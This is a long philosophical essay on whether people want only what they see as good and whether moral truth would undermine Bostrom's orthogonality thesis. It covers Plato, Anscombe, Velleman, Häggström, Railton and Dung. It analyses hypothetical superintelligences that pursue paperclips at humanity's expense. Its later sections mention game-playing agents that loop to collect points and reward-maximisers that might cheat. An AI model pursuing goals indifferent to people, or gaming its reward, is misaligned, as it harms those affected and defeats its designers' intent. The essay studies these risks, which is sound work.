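In the *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Plato argues for something like the claim that people want only what they see some good in. Meno, a young visitor to Athens, proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates thinks the first half of this definition adds nothing, because everybody desires good things. Meno says that some people desire bad things, so Socrates takes him through the possibilities.

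1. Someone who desires a bad thing either believes that it is good or knows that it is bad.
2. If he believes that it is good, he really desires something good and is mistaken about the thing in front of him.
3. If he knows that it is bad, he thinks either that it will benefit him or that it will harm him.
4. If he thinks that it will benefit him, he doesn't know that it is bad after all.
5. If he thinks that it will harm him, he knows that it will make him miserable to that extent.
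6. Nobody wants to be miserable.
7. So nobody desires a bad thing while knowing that it is bad.

"Bad" here means bad for the person who gets it, so even Thrasymachus, who argues that injustice benefits the unjust, could accept every step of the argument. Barney points out in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* that Meno's examples of good things are health, wealth and public office, which makes "evil" a misleading translation.

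The second step is questionable. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, not knowing she was his mother. Socrates would have to deny that Oedipus wanted to marry his mother, and Barney notes that Socrates gives no reason for always describing a desire as the person who has it would. But this hardly affects the guise of the good, since Oedipus did see some good in marrying Jocasta.

The sixth step is harder to defend. A man may hate hangovers, know that a fifth glass of wine will give him one, and want the glass anyway. Barney thinks Plato doesn't need to deny this. On this reading, Plato claims that we want a thing only when we see something valuable in it, such as pleasure or honour, not that we want everything as a means to our overall happiness. The drinker sees that the wine will be pleasant. This makes Plato's view more believable, but it also means people can want what they know to be bad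 for them on the whole.

The argument also doesn't cover things that are neither good nor bad. Counting sand need not make anyone miserable, so the last few steps don't apply to it. In another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that we do neutral things, such as walking, for the sake of something good. His examples include people who take medicine to get well and people who go to sea to make money. These people have a further purpose, but it doesn't follow that every possible agent must.

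Scholars still disagree about what Socrates means when he says that everyone desires the good. On the reading that *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6* (2006) calls subjectivist, people desire what they think is good. But in the *Gorgias* Socrates says that people want only what really *is* good, so a tyrant who rules unjustly isn't doing what he wants. Barney takes this as a clarification. Someone who reaches for the pepper and picks up the salt was trying to get pepper. Similarly, a person who desires something is trying to get what is really valuable, and may fail.

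### A saucer of mud

Anscombe revived the doctrine in *Intention* (1957). Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud and, when we ask what for, says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we would keep trying to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would like to have something to call his own. She calls any such answer a *desirability characterisation*, and once he has given one, we can stop asking what the good of it is. If he rejects all our suggestions and offers none of his own, she thinks it makes no sense to say he wants the mud.

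So Anscombe thinks people can want any object, but only for some good they see in it. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her as saying that the good a person has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rash can be wrong about the mud, but what he wants it for must really be a good of some kind, as health is. This is stronger than the claim that people must believe their goals are good.

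Anscombe may have found only a limit to our understanding of other people. If a man crossed a marsh in the rain to get his mud, paid a week's wages for it and wept when somebody spilled it, most of us would say that he wanted it very much and that we had no idea why. Anscombe could answer that we are assuming he saw something in it that he couldn't put into words. That assumption is natural when we are talking about a human being, but we may not need it to predict what he will do next.

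### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, who helped to change Foot's mind about practical rationality, described a man in an even stranger state. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he turns it on. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't mind silence. Quinn used the case to attack the theory that a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, and that having one gives a person a reason to act on it. The radio man has the disposition, but it doesn't seem to make turning on a radio sensible, even from his own point of view. Quinn concludes that a bare urge gives nobody a reason. He thinks the man lacks any sense that it is good in some way for a radio to be on.

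A follower of Hume can reply that the man lacks a feeling instead. Suppose that the thought of every radio playing fills him with pleasure and the thought of a silent one upsets him. He is still eccentric, but it is less clear that he has no reason at all to turn radios on. Defenders of the guise of the good will say that he now sees good in turning them on, namely the pleasure. But the pleasure might come first, without his judging that anything is good, as it presumably does when a baby reaches for a rattle.

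Even if Quinn is right, his conclusion is about reasons, not about which agents could exist. His example requires us to imagine a man who turns on radios without seeing any good in it, and we can also imagine that this man is clever. He might take a job in an electrical shop, learn to pick locks, and persuade a hotel to put a radio in every bedroom. Quinn could say that the man had no reason to do any of this, but he would still succeed in turning on many radios.

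### Wanting what is bad

Critics of the doctrine think that people's desires are less orderly than it implies. Michael Stocker, in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), called the view that only the good attracts us "clearly and simply false" (quoted in Boyle and Lavin, *Goodness and Desire*, 2009). Some of his cases involve people who see the good but don't want it. A politician who once cared about suffering all over the world now cares only about his family and friends. He knows how much he could still do for others but has no desire to do it. Depression and exhaustion can have the same effect.

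These cases show that seeing good in something doesn't always make us want it. They don't settle whether we can want something without seeing any good in it, which the guise of the good rules out. Stocker's other cases bear on that question more directly, because in them people want something precisely because it will harm themselves or someone else.

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, explains how such desires are possible by comparing desire with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining treats this as true, and so does someone who assumes it for the sake of argument or daydreams about it. Only the believer is trying to get the answer right, and he will normally give up the belief if he finds that the evidence is against it. That is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", though anybody can assume it and work out which shelves he could reach.

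Velleman thinks that defenders of the doctrine treat desire as if it aimed at the good in the way that belief aims at the truth. He agrees that to desire something is to treat it as a thing to bring about, and he doesn't object to calling this "regarding it as good". But wishing and hoping involve this too. He suggests that desire differs from them because we desire only what seems attainable. Someone may wish that she had been born in ancient Athens, but she can't desire it in the way she desires lunch. We have no similar evidence that we can desire only what seems good. If desire did aim at the good, wanting something as bad would be impossible, just as it is impossible to believe "I am taller than I really am".

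This last step depends on examples that a defender can dispute. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought we could still ask him what the good of evil was, and he might answer that goodness is slavish and that he keeps his liberty by rejecting it. Velleman complains that this turns him into "a rather sappy Satan", who loves liberty and glory like everybody else, whereas a real Satan would want evil while correctly judging it to be bad.

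In Velleman's other example, a man in despair stays in, draws the curtains and smashes his crockery. He finds the idea of trying to feel better ridiculous, so that isn't why he does it. If smashing plates seemed to him a good thing to do, even for someone in his condition, he would deliberately not do it. Velleman says the man still acts for a reason, because given his despair it makes sense to do something worthless.

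A defender can reply that the man must see something good in the smashing, or he would have had no more reason to do it than to do the washing-up. Perhaps it seems honest, or fitting. Barney proposes a strategy of this kind, in which people who seem perverse are in fact seeking something familiar, such as vindication or surprise. The reply has some force, because "it makes sense" sounds rather like praise. But it also seems too easy, because if fitting one's mood is enough to make an act seem good, it is hard to think of any act that would count against the doctrine.

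Velleman also argues from the case of small children, who want things long before they have any idea that a thing can be worth wanting. We seem to teach them that idea by disciplining the desires they already have. So not every desire can consist of a judgement that something is desirable. A defender of the view that we want only what we see as good might reply that a child can see a rattle as good without having the concept, much as she can see that it is round before she knows any geometry. But then it is unclear what seeing it as good adds to wanting it.

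Kieran Setiya attacks the doctrine as an account of intentional action. Someone who acts for a reason can usually say why he is doing what he is doing. Setiya thinks this requires a belief about what is moving him, which need not include a belief that it *justifies* what he does. A smoker can say that he is lighting up because he craves a cigarette, add that the craving doesn't justify it, and still be smoking intentionally. Some critics answer that it matters where such a belief comes from. A man might learn from a psychologist that he counts stairs because of a childhood fright, and this would explain his counting without being his reason for it. That is true, but the smoker knows about his craving without being told, and he still doesn't think smoking is a good idea.

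Setiya also doubts the claim that most attracted Anscombe to the doctrine, that seeing an action as good is enough to make it intelligible. If the sand-counter told us only that counting sand was good, we would be as puzzled as before. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* replies that the objection has force only because defenders have said so little about how seeing an action as good makes sense of it. Anscombe, too, would want to hear what was good about counting sand.

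### Do paperclips look good to the machine?

Davidson gives a reason to think that any planner must see good in its goal. A cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. In a passage that Velleman quotes, Davidson points out that nothing interesting follows from the premises "adding sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste". The cook needs a premise such as "it is desirable to improve the taste". By the same reasoning, Bostrom's paperclip machine needs something like "it is desirable that there should be more paperclips" before it can conclude that it should buy steel.

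If this is right, the machine does see paperclips as good, and the doctrine doesn't rule out its goal. The same goes for counting sand or anything else we could put into the premise.

Someone may object that the machine only has a formula that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and that ranking outcomes is not the same as seeing good in them. That may well be so. A defender of the doctrine can then say that the machine doesn't truly want paperclips, and Quinn could add that it has no reason to make them. But it will go on forecasting markets and designing factories exactly as before, and people will be in just as much danger of being turned into paperclips. Bostrom's thesis doesn't require the machine to want anything in the human sense.

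Barney finds a similar dilemma in Plato. If anything can count as good, no example can refute the doctrine, but it comes close to saying that people desire what they desire. If only some things count, the doctrine has more content, but perverse and primitive desires may be counterexamples. Anscombe restricts what can count by requiring a real form of good. A human collector could meet this requirement by saying that paperclips are neat and useful. The machine may have no answer except that they are paperclips, and Anscombe would then have to deny that it wants them, though this again changes only how we describe the machine.

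Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, argues that Plato held a more demanding version, on which we believe that whatever we do is fine and virtuous, and fits our own idea of living well. His main example is Callicles in the *Gorgias*, who praises luxury and licentiousness and says that they *are* virtue. If this version were true of every agent, no agent could pursue a goal it thought contemptible. That would rule out Velleman's Satan, and probably the man with the crockery. But it puts no limit on what an agent's idea of living well might be, and Callicles's includes licentiousness. It also doesn't apply to a machine that has no such idea.

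So the doctrine might rule out an agent that sees no good in its goal and still wants it the way Meno wants gold. It doesn't rule out any particular goal, or any level of skill in pursuing one.

It could still matter why an agent sees good in its goal. Hobbes thought "good" was just a name people give to whatever they desire. Barney takes Plato to hold the opposite, that we desire things because we already believe they are valuable, and are trying to judge their value correctly. She grants that this sets no limit on what people might desire. But someone who wants a thing because he thinks it valuable may stop wanting it when he finds out that it isn't. If the paperclip machine wanted paperclips for that reason, and there were a truth about their value for it to discover, a good enough argument might change its goal. If it has only a formula that counts paperclips, it has made no judgement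 about their value that an argument could correct.

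## If reason does require goodness, is the orthogonality thesis false?

Suppose Kant or Korsgaard was right, and Al would stop cheating his neighbours if he were fully rational. That would refute the immoralist, but it might not refute Bostrom, whose thesis is not about full rationality. He describes several ways an agent could be extremely intelligent and still have bad goals, even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people by themselves.

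### Bostrom's defences

One possibility is that the agent's other desires are stronger. A gambler may know that he ought to spend his wages on his children, and want to, but go to the racetrack anyway. Similarly, the paperclip machine might be somewhat reluctant to kill people but want paperclips much more.

This defence works if moral knowledge produces only *some* motivation. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for roughly four paperclips, so even a slight reluctance might save people from a machine that wanted them for their iron, though not if they lived where it wanted to build a factory. The defence fails if moral knowledge always produces the strongest motive, because no desire could then override it. Even if the defence works, a machine that feels this reluctance no longer cares *only* about paperclips. That is probably still compatible with the words "more or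 less any final goal", because the machine would do nearly everything it would have done without the reluctance.

An intelligent agent might also never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it to be good. Someone can be a brilliant engineer without asking what he owes to strangers. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of the topic, points out that Bostrom only has to deny that intelligence guarantees such beliefs. That claim is harder to refute than a prediction that superintelligent machines will lack them. Still, this defence gets weaker as the agent gets more intelligent. The engineer may have been too busy to think about ethics, but that explanation is less plausible for a machine that could read every book on the subject in an afternoon.

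An agent might also be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires. Natural selection is hardly a superintelligence, but it produced eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything, so something can solve hard design problems without a mind like ours. A theory about what beliefs do to people would tell us little about such an agent. However, Bostrom adds that this defence of the thesis works only if someone could build such a machine to pursue any given final goal, which is close to what he wanted to show.

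Those three defences are for people who think Hume was wrong about motivation. Bostrom has a further answer for people who also believe there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. He suggests that fully understanding them might require a faculty that planning does not. A woman born without a sense of smell could learn the chemistry of perfume and run a successful perfume company without knowing what is nice about the smell of roses. Similarly, if nobody can fully understand why pain is bad without having felt it, a machine with no feelings might plan superbly without fully understanding the moral facts.

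To outwit people and turn them into paperclips, a machine would need to predict what they will do, which depends on their morals. But it would only need to know what they *think* is wrong, just as an atheist who studies a devout family can predict exactly which foods they will refuse without believing that God forbade them. The argument that the machine would have to understand morality itself is stronger if people sometimes change their behaviour because they discover a moral truth. If opponents of slavery came to oppose it because they saw that it was wrong, a machine that couldn't see this might have failed to predict their opposition, though it could still have learned a lot from their pamphlets.

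### Does the definition do all the work?

Bostrom may seem to have protected his thesis by making it trivial. Whenever a critic describes an ability that would make agents good, he can reply that this ability isn't part of what he means by "intelligence". He uses the word this way because he wants to know what different kinds of machines would *do*, and a machine might fail every test that philosophers set for rationality and still be powerful enough to change the world. This is a good reason to be interested in instrumental rationality, but it doesn't show that an agent could have any amount of it without the rest of reason.

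Bostrom's definition leaves that question open, since excellent planning might require the faculty that reveals moral truths. If it does, a machine without that faculty would plan badly, and the thesis would be false even on his definition. So the definition doesn't make the thesis trivial. But Bostrom says only that the thesis could be true *if* a machine can plan well without the faculty that reveals moral truths, and he gives no general argument that it can.

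Even if reason requires goodness, that makes the orthogonality thesis false only if great skill at planning also requires the rest of reason.

### Häggström's tall order

Häggström, a mathematician, lists three conditions that would have to be true for moral truth to make every superintelligence good. He takes them from his earlier paper *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and calls the set the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

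- There are objective moral truths. This is moral realism.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are. Häggström calls this cognitivism, but philosophers usually use that word for the view that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false.
- Knowing the moral truth compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it. Häggström calls this internalism. It is stronger than motivational internalism, which says only that the agent will feel some pull.

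The argument needs all three. If there are no moral truths, the machine can still learn a lot about morality, such as what the Ten Commandments forbid and how much suffering a plan would cause. Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to win at Go and that accepts that killing everyone would break the commandments. It can answer that it cares about Go and not about the commandments, and there is no further moral fact for it to have missed.

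If there are moral truths but intelligence can't reach them, the machine may never find them. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but no amount of intelligence will reveal it now. Moral truths might be out of reach for a different reason. McDowell thought that some people can't see moral reasons without a conversion or a better upbringing, and the machine may have had no upbringing at all.

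If the machine knows the truth but the knowledge doesn't compel it to act, it may be like Al, who knows that cheating is wrong and doesn't care, or like the gambler, who cares a little.

Even if all three conditions hold, the machine might not be good *for us*. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered what would happen if the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it would rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design, so it would use us as raw material. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine converts nearly the whole accessible universe and leaves us the Milky Way. But if the Tall Order is true, the moral truth would compel the machine, and we could not get it to accept this compromise.

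Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true. He remarks on how kind the universe would be if it were true, since its laws would allow intelligent beings to exist and also guarantee that they work for the good once they are intelligent enough.

### The argument from moral realism

Defenders of the thesis have sometimes avoided this question. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, Armstrong sets moral realism aside because it is contentious and no observation can settle it at present. He takes his own question to be mainly empirical. But we can't set moral realism aside completely if its truth affects which goals intelligent agents will have. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues in six steps that it does.

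1. There are moral truths.
2. Greater intelligence tends to make an agent's beliefs truer.
3. So it tends to make an agent's moral beliefs truer.
4. Believing that something is wrong gives an agent a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, and those beliefs will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

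The conclusion is about what is likely, so someone could accept it and still think an exceptional superintelligence might care only about paperclips. The post concedes that the argument doesn't refute the claim that such an agent is among the possible designs, and that anyone who denies a general connection between moral beliefs and motivation can reject step 4.

A commenter on the post adds that several tendencies towards an outcome may not make it probable. Suppose a superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the moral truth, and that truth, once reached, has a 60 per cent chance of governing its final goals. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that the machine becomes moral in this way is only 42 per cent.

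A blogger who defended much the same argument in 2023 was less confident of the conclusion, and put the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50 per cent. He starts from Parfit's Tuesday man, who he thinks would stop ignoring Tuesday's pain if he were fully rational. Similarly, he thinks a mind vastly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He sees planning as just one part of reasoning, and thinks a machine would become dangerous by getting good at reasoning about everything. It would have to learn mathematics, for instance, and he sees no reason why a machine that can discover mathematical truths couldn't also discover moral ones, since neither are physical objects.

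He also has a good reply to people who say they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip machine. We can also imagine a mind that denies evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else. We should still expect a real superintelligence to accept evolution, so being able to imagine a mind is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would be like if somebody built one.

But a mind that denied evolution would be surprised when bacteria became resistant to antibiotics, while a mind that knew everything about suffering and didn't care about it need not be surprised by anything. Good reasoners usually give up false beliefs because those beliefs lead to failed predictions and failed plans, but indifference to suffering doesn't make a plan for producing paperclips fail. The comparison with mathematics supports the idea that a machine could *learn* moral truths, but not that learning them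 would make it good, because a person can know arithmetic perfectly and use it to embezzle.

The blogger also answers Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough desire could override moral knowledge. He says that people have overcome evolved desires by reflecting on them, and that a machine could do the same. People do overcome such desires, but often with the help of something else they care about. Someone may give up revenge because she loves her children and doesn't want them to grow up in a feud. The paperclip machine has no second desire that could help it in this way.

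Part of his optimism comes from a wager. He thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely, and that if it is false, there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing matters, in which case it wouldn't be bad for everyone to die. So he sees only a 7.5 per cent chance that realism is false and that this should worry us. But this calculation is about whether we should mind if a machine turned us into paperclips, and doesn't make a machine any less likely to do it.

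*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a bolder version of the realist argument, claiming that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective moral values whether or not its designers want it to. Yet the paper also points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that nobody would deserve praise or blame if we couldn't. If a genuine moral agent can break moral laws, then being one doesn't guarantee that an AI will follow them.

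### Railton and Dung

The realist argument would be stronger if learning to be moral were part of learning to be intelligent. The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that it may be. He suggests that the ability to respond to evidence may have a common root with sensitivity to ethical concerns, by which he roughly means a reliable ability to notice the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. If so, nobody could easily remove the ethical ability from a highly intelligent machine without badly damaging the rest of its intelligence. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

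A child's education shows how reason might depend on goodness. Children learn most of what they know from other people, and a child who didn't care what anyone else felt or meant might learn language badly and history even worse. It is harder to say whether this applies to a machine that learns from a billion documents, because documents don't react to whether the learner is paying attention.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which also ties learning to values, calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. But the values tied to learning are not always moral values, as when a fox learns what it needs to know to eat hens.

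Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that Railton's suggestion is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. At most, it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, by making a bad superintelligence improbable. Dung then argues that it doesn't conflict with the spirit either, because the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence whose final goal is to make paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world and always know what it ought to do, but still not care, because doing it would not produce more paperclips.

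This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a talent for ethics makes people ethical. But it may not answer Railton, who talks about *responding* appropriately to ethical features as well as noticing them. A man who sees a child drowning, correctly judges that he should help, and walks on has not responded appropriately. If the common root includes being moved to act, Railton's suggestion is about goals as well as reasoning. Dung says that a critic of the thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and Railton's suggestion can be read as claiming this. But Railton lacks evidence that it is true of minds unlike ours.

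Another objection is that people often reflect on their final goals and change them, so we might expect a superintelligence to do so too. Dung answers that we could identify people's final goals with basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not convincing, because a woman who spends forty years restoring a cathedral may want it restored for its own sake, and she could come to think that she should have built a hospital instead. Dung also answers that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines but not in humans.

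Dung also considers Häggström's argument and grants it motivational internalism without exceptions. (Many internalists claim less, for example that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, which a superintelligence may not be.) He cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

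His main reply is that internalism tells us what counts as a moral judgement, not what moral judgements will cause. Suppose we refuse to call anyone a friend unless he would help us in trouble. Then all our friends would help us, but a charming man we meet at a bar is no more likely to help than before. Likewise, internalism allows that a machine could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

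A realist could reply that such a machine must be ignorant of something, since there is a true judgement it fails to make. A superintelligence is supposed to exceed us in virtually every field, so perhaps it couldn't have this gap. But the gap would not affect its ethics papers, its predictions or its factories, just as the perfume maker loses no customers by not knowing how roses smell. To rule out such a machine, the realist would have to show that a planner needs the missing knowledge.

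Dung offers some tentative evidence that goals and abilities are separate in machines. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the designers choose a rule that awards points, and the system gradually changes its behaviour to earn more of them. Designers can train a system to excel under almost any such rule, as long as it doesn't award points too rarely. The rule can even be silly. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

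This is real evidence, but limited in two ways. First, the system may not end up wanting what the rule for awarding points rewards. If a man gives his dog a biscuit whenever it brings him the newspaper, the dog may come to want biscuits, newspapers or his approval. Dung avoids this difficulty by using "goal" to describe a pattern of behaviour, but that pattern need not match the reward either, since a dog may still fetch newspapers when there are no biscuits. Second, skill at a video game is much narrower than the ability to solve all sorts of real-world problems. Dung says it is an open question whether designers could train that broader ability with any rule they chose. If only a few rules would work, that would indirectly limit the goals a superintelligence could have.

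### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, general and instrumental. They try to repair the argument by using the word in one sense throughout.

If "intelligence" always means general intelligence, a defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that a superintelligence can't reflect on its goals, or doesn't, or never changes them as a result, or changes them but doesn't act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so a mind with more of the same intelligence should be able to do so too.

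Suppose instead that "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would then be a threat to everyone. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games if it had more computers, or if its opponents were dead. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why a machine that can step back from the board to think about its electricity supply couldn't step back further and consider whether winning at chess matters.

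Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program. They think people who fear such machines draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts it could have and those it could not. These people suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, yet they seem to suppose that it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because being stabbed hurts.

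Häggström agrees that the line would be arbitrary but says that nobody needs to draw it. A superintelligence could *consider* any thought that we can without concluding that the thought is true. Someone who becomes more intelligent, for example, is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the Go program uses "negative utility" to mean "fewer wins at Go", it will reject the claim that, other things being equal, killing everyone has negative utility, and on that definition it will be correct.

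This reply is too quick. Müller and Cannon meant that killing everyone would be morally bad, not that it would be bad for the program's results. Similarly, when a vegetarian tells a butcher that killing pigs is wrong, she doesn't mean that it reduces his income, and he would miss her point if he showed her his accounts. Häggström sees the problem, which is why he goes on to discuss moral realism. There he also admits that his earlier defence was somewhat circular. He had said that if a machine gave up paperclips for a worthier aim, paperclips could never really have been its final goal. This assumes that an intelligent agent can keep such a goal permanently, which is false if the Tall Order is true.

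Häggström does allow that a machine might change its final goal for the sake of the old one. He imagines a more powerful machine capturing the paperclip machine and ordering it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal at once. So a final goal need not be permanent, but moral insight plays no part in this change.

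A better reply to Müller and Cannon would grant that the machine can conclude that killing is wrong, in the ordinary sense of "wrong", and ask what the machine would then do. They consider this reply, which they call moral insight without moral motivation. They say that it needs its own defence, and that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They are right that it needs a defence, but it explains how the thesis could be true of an agent with general intelligence, so it doesn't replace the thesis. They also wonder whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous, but a machine that lacks moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to do other things, such as win at Go.

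Human history is a more direct problem for Müller and Cannon. Some people have reflected on their goals for years and ended up with monstrous ones, so general intelligence at the human level doesn't rule out bad goals. Müller and Cannon give no argument that more intelligence would. They do usefully show that we can't prove a reflective mind could have any goal just by pointing out that an unreflective one could.

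The argument for risk may not need that much. Häggström says that as long as we aren't certain of the Tall Order, it can lower the risk but not remove it. He puts the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also describes a position between the two sides. Suppose an intelligent agent keeps revising its final goal until it settles on one. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order suggests that it could settle on only one. There might instead be a moderate number of such goals. Supporters of two rival football clubs might never change sides, however long they reflected, but a man who had decided to spend his life counting sand might soon think better of it. In that case Müller and Cannon would be right that reflection rules out many goals,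 but some terrible ones might remain.

### Rationality without final goals

Both sides in this dispute ask which final goals an intelligent agent could have. *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, rejects the question, arguing that rational people don't have final goals and that rational machines shouldn't either. It says people instead have *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or art. The essay's use of the word follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice includes ways of acting, standards for judging the results, and the skills and resources people need to continue it.

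The essay's main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. A beautiful theorem is more than a means to future theorems, but it is good partly because of what it makes possible. The essay compares it to a note in a melody, and sums up the idea as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about mathematics promotes it by doing good mathematics, and someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly.

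The essay turns this into a decision rule. The agent gives each action one score for how kind or honest it is, and another for how much kindness or honesty it will lead to later. Both scores have a maximum, which is lower for future results. Suppose an honest agent can award up to 10 points for honesty now and up to 3 for honesty in the future. A blunt and complete answer to a question might score 10 and 1, totalling 11. A tactful answer that leaves out one detail, and makes people readier to be honest in return, might score 9 and 3, totalling 12. Rigging an election to put an honest government in power scores 0 and 3. The tactful answer has the highest total, so the agent chooses it, and it won't rig the election however much honesty the new government would bring. An agent that only wanted as much honesty in the world as possible might well rig it.

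This is an attractive account of how decent people think, and it shows that an intelligent agent need not resemble the paperclip machine. But it doesn't rule out an intelligent agent that does. The essay allows that agents who simply maximise some quantity may also be a natural kind of agent. It also grants, in a note, that we could describe someone who follows a practice as maximising a utility function, though a strange-looking one. So Bostrom could still place her on his graph.

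Not every practice makes people good. In a blood feud, each act of revenge provokes another, and a man who is good at revenge teaches it to his sons. The Gradient's essay acknowledges that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves in this way. It also raises a concern about agents devoted to something harmless. Its example is an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that harvests the Earth for computing power so that it can give one couple better advice. The proposed solution is that the counsellor should also practise kindness, honesty and respect in everything it does. Such a counsellor would leave the Earth alone, but only because, like Aristotle's practically wise person, it already cared about the right things. The essay argues that a machine could learn this kind of care and would be likely to keep it, but this doesn't show that every intelligent machine must have it.

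## Which versions of the thesis are trivial, and which are not?

In several of the disputes about moral realism, a critic of the thesis gave a reason to expect intelligent agents to be good, a defender answered that a bad one could still exist, and the argument stalled there. Both may be right, because the claim that intelligence and goals are independent can mean at least three things.

Whether something is possible, how hard it is, and how common it is are separate questions. People can build a house out of glass bottles, but it is harder than building one out of bricks. Painting a house purple is no harder than painting it white, but few houses are purple because few people want them that way.

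### Three versions

Let *i* be a level of intelligence and *g* a final goal.

- According to the *possibility version*, an agent with both *i* and *g* could exist, for nearly every *i* and *g*. Logicians would write ◇∃*x*(*I*(*x*) = *i* and *G*(*x*) = *g*), where the diamond means "possibly".
- According to the *difficulty version*, giving an intelligent agent an arbitrary goal adds no special difficulty. Let *C*(*g*) be how hard it is to work out how to achieve *g*, and *W*(*g*) how hard the thinking is for an agent that wants *g* for its own sake. Then *W*(*g*) = *C*(*g*).
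- According to the *likelihood version*, the intelligence of the agents that actually arise tells us little or nothing about their goals. If it tells us nothing, then *P*(*g* | *i*) = *P*(*g*). The left side is the probability that an agent has goal *g*, given that its intelligence is *i*. The right side is the probability before we know how intelligent it is.

Suppose there are 200 agents, 100 moderately intelligent and 100 highly intelligent. Fifty of the moderately intelligent agents have good goals, and so do 99 of the highly intelligent ones. An agent picked at random has a 149 in 200 chance of having good goals, or 74.5 per cent. If we learn that it is highly intelligent, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so intelligence and goals are not independent. But the possibility version can still be true, since one highly intelligent agent has bad goals and nothing prevents others from having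 them too. A defender who points to that agent and a critic who points to the other 99 can therefore both be right.

Intelligence and good goals could be independent even if most agents had good goals. If 99 agents in each group had them, knowing an agent's intelligence would not help us predict whether its goals were good, but we would have little to fear from either group. We would have a great deal to fear if only one agent in each group had good goals. Anyone who wants to show that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous needs an estimate of how common bad goals are, and none of the three versions supplies one.

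The likelihood version also makes no sense until we say which agents it is about. It can't be about all possible agents, because there is no obvious way to pick one at random. For example, an agent might want any number of paperclips, and whether we count these as one goal or infinitely many changes the probability of every other goal. The claim does make sense if it is about a group such as the systems that companies will build in the next twenty years, but then we need evidence about those companies.

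### Could such agents exist?

Armstrong defends the possibility version in stages, starting with agents that nobody could build. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to collect as much reward as possible. No other agent does better by more than a fixed margin, whatever the reward is for. So if we reward AIXI for paperclips, we seem to get a supremely intelligent paperclip maker.

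AIXI may not have paperclips as its goal even if it is rewarded for making them, because it maximizes the reward and not the number of paperclips. Similarly, a pupil who cares only about her marks may learn some history, or she may cheat. Arbital makes a similar point about a more limited variant of AIXI, whose goals can only concern its own sensory inputs and which could not easily be redesigned to pursue diamonds. Armstrong avoids this problem by imagining an enormous computer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics and advises an obedient servant inside, and that could predict the actual number of paperclips.

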